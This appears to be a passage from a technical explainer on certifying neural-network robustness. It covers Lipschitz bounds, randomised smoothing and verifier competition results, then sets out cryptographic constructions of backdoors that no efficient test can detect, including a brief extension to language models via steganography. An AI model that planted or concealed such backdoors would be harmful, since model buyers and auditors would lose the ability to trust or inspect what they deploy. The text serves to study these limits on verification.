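*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that the calculation takes one run of the network. The hard part is finding a good value of K. Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of ten layers can double a distance, this bound is K = 1,024, even if the whole network never magnifies an input change that much. With f(x) = 0.8, the certified radius would be less than 0.001.

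The remedy is to use layers that preserve distances. A matrix that only rotates and reflects has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does a product of such matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weights in this form throughout training. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, it shifts some of the values by one position, which also preserves distances. Preserving distances makes it harder for a network to fit its training data, and earlier models of this kind mostly had at most 32 million weights and did poorly on ImageNet. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion weights, and at a Euclidean radius of 1 its certified accuracy on ImageNet is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models.

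### Certifying a smoothed model

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the class f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how robust g is guaranteed to be.

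Suppose f returns class A on x plus noise with probability p > 1/2, and an attacker shifts x by δ. Nothing else is known about f, so the proof has to cover the classifier whose probability of returning A falls the most under this shift. The shift makes points further along δ more likely and points on the other side less likely, so this worst-case classifier returns A everywhere except on the points furthest along δ. Its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ.

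Along this direction, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function. The boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, since a fraction p of the noise falls short of it. After the shift, the probability of class A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

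This exceeds 1/2 as long as the expression in brackets is positive. So g keeps its answer for every change with Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. At p = 0.6, the radius is only 0.13. The formula can't be improved without more information about f, because for any larger change to the input, some classifier with the same p would make g give a different answer.

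In practice, p is unknown and the certifier has to estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of x. This limits the radius even when every copy gets the same answer. If p were below 0.001^(1/n), the chance of n identical answers would be below 0.1%. After n identical answers, the certifier can therefore claim p ≥ 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence, but no more. For σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is:

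| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by classifying many noisy copies of the image. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less than the one before to the largest perturbation the method can certify against. More noise raises this limit, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the predicted label. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image.

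Smoothing works for a network of any size because it certifies the smoothed classifier g, which avoids the hard problem of certifying the original network f. f may still have an adversarial example right next to x. If those errors occupy a tiny region, the noise almost never lands there and g is unaffected, which is also why smoothing can help against some planted triggers. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) also describes the certificate as applying to the smoothed classifier. If the bank certifies g but then uses f because it is faster, the certificate does not apply to the model in use.

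Each decision by g requires running f many times, though far fewer than certification does. Sometimes g returns no answer because no class is clearly ahead. In one of the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, this happened for 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each image and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it happen more often by moving an input close to the point where two classes are equally likely.

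### What current tools can certify

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 neural network verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the main track, it proved 1,982 properties and found violations of another 1,182. Vibecheck finished close behind. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote code from their instructions.

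Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid violation. One early prototype did so 955 times, and the winner once. A false claim of a violation is easy to expose by running the network, but a false certificate may go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation. The organisers therefore include networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, much like the networks in the hardness proof. Eventually, they want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

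Rounding is another source of uncertainty. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each calculation. Near a decision boundary, the same input can count as a violation or not depending on the software that runs the network. For the competition, Ladner and colleagues had to settle this by choosing one version of the software as the standard.

They also report results for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, which they describe as state of the art. For each network, they gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The table shows the network with the higher certified accuracy for each setting. The ImageNet figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), whose method uses an image generator to remove the added noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image.

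| Images | Permitted change | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | branch and bound | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | branch and bound | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per pixel | branch and bound | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 0.5 | smoothing | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 1.0 | smoothing | 79% | 64% |
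| ImageNet | Euclidean length 1.5 | smoothing | 79% | 56% |

Smoothing has improved considerably since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at length 0.5 and 37% at length 1.0. The certified accuracy of the newer model in the table still falls to 0% at length 2.0, as expected from the limit that sampling sets.

For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the hardness of verification explains very little of the low score, since the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of images. The network therefore classifies at least 20% of all test images correctly but has adversarial examples for them within that radius. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also low, because training for certification makes the network less able to fit the data. Models trained only to withstand attacks reach about 73% at this radius, but without certificates.

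Hardness matters more at 2/255. A wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the network in the table is 66.04% to 72.62%. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell which of the two is more robust.

The rows of the table are hard to compare because they concern different kinds of change. On ImageNet, a change of Euclidean length 1.0 could alter one pixel value by 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An image has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. A certificate for length 1.0 therefore covers changing every value by at most about 0.66/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that converting smoothing's Euclidean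 certificates in this way can still give state-of-the-art certificates for changes per pixel. None of these certificates covers rotating the image or placing a sticker on the object, unless the resulting pixel change stays within the radius.

Each certificate also covers only one input. A certified accuracy of 66% suggests that about 66% of new images from the same source could receive a correct and certified label, but each image needs its own calculation. The bank could run this calculation on every application as it arrives. If an applicant has already altered the form by less than the certified radius, the original form also lies within that radius, so it would have received the same decision. The certificate does not show that this decision is correct.

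## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A robustness certificate for a loan application depends only on the finished network, so it holds even if the trainer was dishonest. But certification tools can't produce one for many applications, so a bank that buys its classifier from Snoogle may also want to check the model for tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient check can detect.

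### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, *Train*, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h with the answers +1 and −1. A backdoor for *Train* is a pair of efficient algorithms:

- *Backdoor* takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within the perturbation radius of x for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

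The backdoor is undetectable if classifiers from *Train* and *Backdoor* are computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution. A black-box examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, while a white-box examiner gets the classifier's full description, including all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker level of access, where the examiner sees only averages such as the error rate. The bank's accuracy test uses this level of access.

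An undetectable backdoor must leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged, because anyone testing the model can estimate its error rate. The inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

Undetectability is always relative to a particular *Train*. If honest training always returned the same weights, a white-box examiner could compare them with the model's weights and detect any change. To fool a white-box examiner, the trainer needs something in honest training that varies or that nobody can read.

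A customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service sees an application before and after the change, and might try to learn from such examples how to change others. A backdoor is non-replicable if the examples don't help. Goldwasser and colleagues define this formally by comparing two outsiders who both have the full model, one of whom can also ask Snoogle to activate inputs of their choice. Each outsider tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient outsider with examples, some efficient outsider without them succeeds just as often, up to a negligible difference.

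The definition has to be comparative because h̃ may also have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. It also rules out reusing the activated inputs that Snoogle supplied. Otherwise the outsider could pair one of them with a slightly different unaltered input and present the pair as new.

### A signature check beside the model

A simple checksum can serve as a backdoor. Suppose the trainer divides the coordinates of the input into n groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each. The tampered model answers normally unless the number of non-negative coordinates in every group is odd or even as chosen. An input fixed before the choices are made meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a trillion for n = 40. Someone who knows the choices can make any input meet it by flipping at most one sign per group. However, the choices are visible in the weights, and a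 single input that triggers the backdoor reveals all of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues solve the second problem with a digital signature. Split each input into a main part w, one bit y and a block σ that is long enough to hold a signature. For any model h, the tampered model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature on }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

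The model contains the public verification key, and the backdoor key is the secret signing key. The key holder can get a chosen answer for any input by setting y accordingly and replacing σ with a signature on (w, y). With 500-bit signatures, this changes at most 501 bits. If those bits are the last bits of pixel values in a photograph, at most 501 of about 150,000 values change, each by one step of brightness.

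The loan form is too small for this construction, because the last three digits of an amount have only 1,000 possible values and the bank could try them all. The theorem assumes that the input has room for a full signature.

**Queries don't reveal the backdoor.** The original model h and the tampered model h̃ give the same answer on every input without a valid signature. A black-box examiner's advantage in telling them apart therefore can't exceed the probability of submitting an input with one. An examiner who did this with more than negligible probability could forge signatures, because anyone who has h and the public key can build h̃ and run the same examination on it. By the same argument, even someone with the complete description of h̃ can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from h.

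**Examples don't help an outsider.** Suppose an outsider who has seen many activated inputs produces a new adversarial pair. The altered input almost certainly has no valid signature, since that signature would be a forgery, provided the scheme also prevents new signatures on old messages. So the pair is an ordinary adversarial example. An outsider without examples could have found it too, by replacing the model's verification key with one whose signing key they know, activating inputs themselves and running the same search.

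This construction needs only one-way functions and works for every training procedure, including any that guarantees robust models. This matters for certification because, after the tampering, nearly every input has an adversarial example, but only the key holder can find one. Garg and colleagues used signatures to similar effect in the tasks described earlier, but they wanted to protect the model.

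A reader of the weights may well notice the backdoor, because the signature check sits beside the original model and can override its output. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in their general construction. They also describe a lattice-based signature scheme whose check fits into a four-layer network, so it adds no depth to a model that already has four layers. They think such a network would look more natural, but they can't prove that the backdoor would be undetectable. A bank that recognises the check can reject the model, but it still can't use the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key.

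### One shift that flips every cosine

To fool a white-box examiner, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a method in which most of the weights are random by design. Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a more expensive type of classifier. Honest training draws m weight vectors g₁, …, gₘ, each made up of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and m random phases b₁, …, bₘ between 0 and 1. It never changes them afterwards. It learns only the final weights wᵢ in

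$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

A cosine changes sign when its argument shifts by an odd multiple of π. Suppose that, for some vector s, the product ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ with every weight vector gᵢ is halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to the input then shifts the argument of every cosine by an odd multiple of π, so they all change sign.

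For example, if three cosines are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and their final weights are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, the score is 0.48 − 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.37. The shift changes the cosines to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, so the score becomes −0.37. The shift negates the score whatever the final weights are, so the backdoor works with any method of learning them, including methods that certify robust linear classifiers.

When the trainer is honest, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ follows a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is the length of s, so its fractional part is close to uniform when s is long. A dishonest trainer first picks s as the backdoor key, then draws weight vectors whose products with s all lie very near half-integers. These vectors form almost the same round cloud in d dimensions as honestly drawn ones, but cut into thin parallel layers perpendicular to s. Theorists call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If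 s has length 20, the layers are 1/20 = 0.05 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of about 1.

The layers are hard to detect if continuous learning with errors is hard. The reduction takes samples (y, z) from that problem, keeps only those with z near 1/2, and discards z. The remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussians if z was independent of y, and lie in layers if z was close to the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩, where s now includes the scale factor. An efficient test for layers would therefore solve continuous learning with errors, and so also the lattice problems its hardness is based on. The lattice basis reduction attack by Diakonikolas and Kane doesn't apply because it needs exponentially thin layers, and these are only polynomially thin.

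A white-box examiner therefore can't detect the backdoor either. Once the weight vectors are chosen, the rest of the training is honest, and anyone can carry it out efficiently. Someone given a list of vectors that is either Gaussian or layered could finish the training and hand the resulting model to the examiner. If the examiner could recognise tampered models, their verdict would reveal whether the vectors were layered. The argument also holds if the examiner has the training data.

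The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data therefore wouldn't expose the backdoor, unless it also covered how those numbers were generated.

Because the layers have some thickness, the products differ slightly from half-integers. If each product is off by at most η and the vector of final weights has length 1, the score after the shift differs from the exact reversal by at most a constant times √m·η. The original score must be larger than this error for the answer to flip. The theorem therefore assumes that honest training gives every input a score at least 1/p(m) from zero for some polynomial p, and the construction uses layers thin enough to keep the error below that margin. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*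 that the original proof does not carefully justify its choice of thickness. The gap is harmless because the trainer can choose any polynomial thickness.

### How large the shift is

A shift that touched every coordinate would be easy to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore place the layers in a small random subset of the coordinates and fill the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. For any whole number c, the key can have d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). With a million coordinates and c = 3, the shift changes

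$$(10^6)^{1/3}=100\ \text{coordinates and has length}\quad 2\cdot(10^6)^{1/6}=20.$$

Other values of c give shifts of different sizes:

| c | Changed coordinates | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.3 |

A smaller shift also makes the examiner's problem easier, because the hidden problem has only as many dimensions as the key has nonzero coordinates. For any fixed c, that number grows without limit as d grows, which is enough for the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish whether 100 dimensions are enough in practice, and ten seems clearly too few.

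Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to replicate. The activated input is always x + s, so a customer who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the two to get the key, s.

Outsiders may not need the key to find adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast the backdoor's small shift with natural adversarial examples, which they put at a distance of about √d, or 1,000 for a million coordinates. Concentration of measure guarantees an error within that distance for most inputs, but in a particular model the nearest error can be much closer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in this construction than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

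This may be because the cosine features change quickly as the input moves. For Gaussian weight vectors, the features of two inputs at distance r have a correlation of exp(−2π²r²), which is below 1% at r = 0.5. A model built on such features can change its answer over very short distances, and a shift of length 20 is very large by comparison. The backdoor is still provably undetectable, but in these models outsiders can do most of what it allows without having it.

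### A variant with ReLU features

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons. The untampered model computes the average of max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over m Gaussian weight vectors and outputs +1 if it exceeds a threshold. For an input of length 1, this average is close to 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The tampered weight vectors have a variance of 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to the input raises the neurons' average output above the threshold. The backdoor can only change outputs to +1.

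Detecting the secret direction is the sparse PCA problem (principal component analysis, or PCA, is a method for finding directions of high variance). This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture holds. According to this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of n nodes from one in which someone has fully connected a secret group of k nodes, when k is well below √n.

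The key adds rather little here too. With θ = 1 and an input perpendicular to the secret direction, a shift of length 3 along that direction raises the average from 0.40 to about 1.74. But a shift of the same length in any ordinary direction perpendicular to the input raises it to about 1.26, because the input becomes longer. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction to show that their approach is general, and they did not try to optimise it.

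Both white-box constructions concern networks with a single hidden layer of untrained random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend similar ideas to practical image classifiers, under different assumptions and notions of undetectability.

### Tests on small models

Collins and colleagues built the Fourier-feature backdoor with ordinary numerical software to test whether it behaves as the theorem predicts. Their inputs had 64 to 128 coordinates, and the keys changed 5 to 40 of them. In the main experiment, the tampered model classified 68.8% of unaltered inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an untampered model. The key flipped 87% of answers at first and 99.8% with thinner layers, which fits the error bound of √m·η.

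A random fake key flipped 49% of answers. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key, but it also supports the point that outsiders can attack without that key. If random shifts behave independently, someone who tries ten of them has about a 99.9% chance of finding one that flips a given answer. The real key is more convenient because it works nearly every time.

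They then ran six statistical tests on the weights and on the models' answers, checking, for example, whether the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, whether the weight matrix has unusual eigenvalues, and whether the two models are equally confident. None found a significant difference. Collins and colleagues also found no difference when they applied the tests to two honest models, and they argue that this rules out a lack of statistical power. But this comparison shows only that the tests rarely raise false alarms, not that they would catch a backdoor.

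Passing such tests at these sizes is no evidence of cryptographic hardness, as Collins and colleagues say, because the hardness results describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows. Factoring is likewise believed to become hard as numbers grow, but a small number such as 77 is easy to factor. General tests of shape and variance also don't search for a hidden direction, so a specialised method might succeed where all six tests failed.

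Collins and colleagues note that the backdoor might also be discovered through records of its use. People who use the backdoor add the same vector to every input, so if the bank keeps records of all applications, the repeated shift could leave a pattern in them. The definition of undetectability covers only the model, not these records.

### Backdoors in models that nobody can read

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024) proved that it can if honest training ends by obfuscating the model.

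Kalavasis and colleagues call this final step obfuscation, which turns a program into one that computes the same function with similar computing resources but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods, or because the weights could reveal private training data. The theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. To apply it to a neural network, they convert the network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network.

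Obfuscating the model with the signature check is not enough for a proof. The guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and the honest and tampered models give different answers on signed inputs. A pseudorandom generator can solve this problem. Suppose the model contains an extra branch that runs only if the generator maps a certain part of the input to a fixed string B.

1. Let B be truly random and twice as long as the generator's seed. Almost certainly no seed produces B, so the branch never runs and the model computes the same function as the honest one. After obfuscation, no efficient test can tell whether the branch is there.
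2. Now let B be the generator's output on a secret seed. No efficient test can notice the replacement, because the generator's outputs look random.

The final model is therefore computationally indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest model, but anyone can trigger its branch by putting the secret seed into the input. The trainer can make the backdoor non-replicable by also requiring the input to contain a valid signature. A customer who sees an input that triggers the branch then learns the seed but not the signing key.

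The theorem holds for any training method followed by obfuscation, and it assumes only that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for both. However, the known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the honest models are rather contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits. A bank can avoid this kind of backdoor by insisting on an ordinary network with readable weights, but if it accepts an obfuscated network, it may have no efficient way to detect one.

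Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models. Text has no equivalent of the last bits of a pixel value, where a small change goes unnoticed, so the researchers assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in the wording of an ordinary-looking text.

### When unlimited computing power hardly helps

An examiner with unlimited time could detect all of these backdoors, for example by searching every direction for layers. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues leaves even such an examiner with only a small advantage. It applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

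- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes A.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If g is the function they compute, then α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v, with β/α not too large.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

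The adversarial examples are also of a different kind. The key holder gets two distant inputs with almost the same output, rather than a small change that alters the output. The handwritten 3 that became a 5 without changing the model's answer was one such example.

The backdoor key is a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer's m outputs are nearly the same for x + z as for x, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much. An ordinary change of the same length would typically move each of those outputs by about √n.

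People can't see a change of one step in each pixel, so it is reasonable for a model to ignore the change. It is more worrying that multiples of z also work. Bogdanov and colleagues used a multiple large enough to visibly alter an image of a boot, and the model still placed the altered image much closer to the original than to another image of a boot. Such pairs could cause false matches in an image-matching system.

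#### Why honest and tampered matrices are close

Honest matrices also have vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ vectors with entries of ±1. For a small number κ, a fixed one of them satisfies |⟨a, z⟩| ≤ κ√n with probability of about 0.8κ, where a is a random Gaussian row. It satisfies this for all m rows with probability of about (0.8κ)ᵐ. The expected number of suitable vectors is therefore

$$2^n\,(0.8\,\kappa)^m$$

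which exceeds 1 as soon as κ is somewhat larger than 2^(−n/m). So almost every honest model of this type has such adversarial examples, and the dishonest trainer differs from everyone else in knowing one of the vectors.

The trainer gets this knowledge by choosing z at random first and then drawing a matrix A that suits it. The result is not exactly Gaussian, because matrices with many suitable vectors come up too often, just as picking children at random selects large families too often. The probability density of each matrix is weighted by N(A), the number of suitable vectors it has. The distortion would be serious if N(A) varied a lot among honest matrices. The main technical step in the proof is to show that it varies little, because the average of N(A)² is only slightly larger than the square of the average of N(A).

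The two kinds of model are then statistically close, so no examiner has an advantage above about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, in telling them apart. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 3%.

This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test comes close to the limit. The examiner adds up the squares of all the entries in A. For an honest matrix, the expected total is mn, or a billion in this example. In a tampered matrix, every row has almost no component along z, which lowers the expected total by about m, or 1,000. The standard deviation is √(2mn), or about 45,000, so testing a single matrix gives the examiner an advantage of only about one percentage point. An examiner with 18,000 models from the same trainer would do better, because the combined shortfall would be about three standard deviations.

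The construction therefore doesn't meet the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, which requires a negligible advantage. But its bound doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, so a fast algorithm for lattice problems would not make the tampering easier to detect.

#### What the key is worth

Computational hardness still matters for a different reason, because an outsider who could find z would have the same power as the trainer. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as a ratio. It compares the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, using any two different inputs, with the distance that the key guarantees for every input. A backdoor is meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1. They prove a strength of at least about

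$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot\beta/\alpha}$$

assuming that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For the example above, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹. The best known efficient algorithm for finding such vectors only gets κ down to the order of √(m/n), or about 0.03, while the trainer can reach about 10⁻³⁰¹.

This part of the proof needs the constraint on the later layers. If those layers could shrink distances without limit, an outsider might exploit them to find two inputs with nearly equal outputs, without solving the hard problem in the first layer. The limit is loose enough to allow leaky ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant, often 0.01. Ten layers of such neurons might contribute a factor of 10²⁰ to β/α, which is negligible next to 10³⁰¹. An ordinary ReLU isn't allowed, because it maps all negative values to zero.

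The same constraint rules out most classifiers, including the bank's. A network that reduces its input to ten class scores has to discard information, so its later layers can't preserve distances. The theorem fits networks that turn each input into a long list of numbers for later comparison. Bogdanov and colleagues trained such a network on small images of clothing. Its first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output correctly labeled about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

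The trainer could also use the key honestly, to prove who made the model. Anyone can check a published z by running the model on the all-zero input and on z and comparing the outputs. Only the trainer could have produced such a vector efficiently.

For the clothing network, n/m is only about 3, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues also tested matrices with n = 100 and m = 10, in which they planted a vector z that gave Az a length of about 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms got this length down to 0.03. But matrices of this size without a planted vector rarely have a vector with κ much below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the proof of statistical closeness doesn't cover the planted one. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect such strong backdoors, but leave the question open.

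## Whether a planted weakness can be told from ordinary fragility

If a dishonest trainer can make a fragile model look exactly like a robust one, a certifier seems to have an impossible job. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some honest training procedure returns classifiers with no adversarial examples within a given radius.
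2. That procedure has an undetectable backdoor, so a dishonest trainer can return a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example within the radius.
3. A certifier has to be efficient to be of any use.
4. No efficient procedure can tell the two classifiers apart, so no certifier can accept the robust one and decline the other.

They add that this would apply to any robust training method that anyone might invent in future.

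The conclusion follows from the definition of undetectability, because a certifier is itself a test. Let p be the probability that it accepts an honestly trained model, and q the probability that it accepts a tampered one. Its distinguishing advantage is |p − q|, which must be at most some negligible ν. If the certifier never accepts a tampered model, then q = 0 and

$$p\;=\;|p-q|\;\le\;\nu$$

so it almost never accepts an honest model either. A certifier that accepts 95% of honest models also accepts 95% of tampered ones, up to a negligible difference.

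The same reasoning covers certificates for single inputs. An examiner can draw a random input and ask for a certificate at the backdoor's radius. No valid certificate exists on the tampered model, since the key holder can change the model's answer on every input. If the certifier is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, it can certify at most about 0.1% of inputs on honestly trained models.

A model could be robust without anyone being able to check that it is. Cryptography has many facts of this kind. For example, a random string is almost never an output of a pseudorandom generator, but any efficient procedure that confirmed this for a noticeable share of random strings, without ever wrongly confirming it for the generator's own outputs, would break the generator.

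### What certificates rule out

The inequality also works in the other direction. Suppose an efficient certifier succeeds on a share p of inputs when the model is honest, and suppose the key holder can change the answer within the certified radius on a share s of inputs. A sound certifier can then certify at most 1 − s of the inputs to the tampered model. If the backdoor is undetectable, this share can't be noticeably lower than p, so

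$$s\;\le\;1-p+\nu$$

When honest models come with certificates for every input, an undetectable backdoor within the certified radius is impossible.

The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 verification results had a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Suppose Snoogle delivers a network of this type with a signature check that reads the last bit of some pixel values. Activating the backdoor changes those values by 1/255, so no image can have a valid certificate at 2/255, and certified accuracy falls to zero. The bank would notice this without recognising the signature check, provided it knew what honest training usually achieves. A backdoor that worked only on the other 34% of images could escape this test. (The theory defines efficiency by how running time grows, whereas the competition used a fixed time limit, but the counting is the same.)

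An honest trainer who has a proof of robustness could deliver it with the model, so the certifier wouldn't have to find one. A dishonest trainer can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. The impossibility result covers only examiners who receive the model alone. Supplying a proof helps only for networks that have a short proof of robustness, and some probably don't.

The argument therefore matters for models that are robust but can't be certified. Most image networks have no robustness to certify, so a certifier should reject them whether or not someone tampered with them. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best networks trained on adversarial examples withstand known attacks on roughly twice as many images as the best certified network is certified for. The first premise is plausible for many of those images, but no one has proved the second for this kind of training when the examiner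 can read the weights.

### Which constructions start from a robust model

The signature backdoor works with any training procedure, so the honest model can be perfectly robust. But its proof only covers examiners who submit queries, and they can't certify robustness even when no cryptography is involved. Suppose someone reverses a robust model's answer on one randomly chosen input near x. If N inputs lie within the radius, a certifier that makes T queries finds the change with probability at most T/N. If an attacker can freely flip 500 bits, N is about 10¹⁵⁰, so even 10¹⁸ queries would almost certainly miss the change.

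The signature adds a way for someone to exploit the weakness on every input, in a model that still runs efficiently. If the honestly trained model is robust, the tampered one is computationally robust against everyone except the key holder.

The construction by Kalavasis and colleagues satisfies all the premises for an examiner who has the full description of the model, because honest training can obfuscate a robust network. The inequality above implies that obfuscation also destroys any easy certificate within the backdoor's radius. If the original network had a simple bound on how fast its output can change, an efficient examiner cannot establish that bound from the obfuscated version. A buyer who accepts obfuscation therefore gives up readable weights and, unless the trainer supplies a separate proof, certification.

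The Fourier-feature backdoor is undetectable in an ordinary network, even to someone who can read the weights, but the first premise fails in this case. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that models built on random features have natural adversarial examples, although they cite evidence that such models may be more robust than usual.

Learning the final weights with a method that certifies linear classifiers doesn't help much, because the certificate covers changes to the cosine values, and a small change to the input can alter those values a lot. Moving the input by a distance r moves the list of m cosines by at most 2πr times the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is about √m + √d. The score is at most √m, because the final weights have length 1. The resulting certificate for the input has a radius of at most about

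$$\frac{\sqrt m}{2\pi(\sqrt m+\sqrt d)}\;<\;\frac{1}{2\pi}\;\approx\;0.16$$

The backdoor key always has length greater than 2. The certificate and the backdoor can coexist only because the certified radius is far smaller than the key's length.

### When outsiders do better than the key holder

The more serious objection to the Fourier-feature construction is that people without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this objection to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

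An outsider can reverse the answer by adding random vectors to the input until one works, which takes two attempts on average. After a random shift of length r, only a fraction exp(−2π²r²) of the original score remains on average, and the rest of the new score is random with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At r = 1 that fraction is about three billionths. With a million cosines the original score is at most 1,000, so at most 0.000003 of it remains, and the sign of the new score is close to a coin toss, as it was for the fake keys that Collins and colleagues tried. A shift of length 1 is also much shorter than the key, which had length 20 in the earlier example with a million coordinates.

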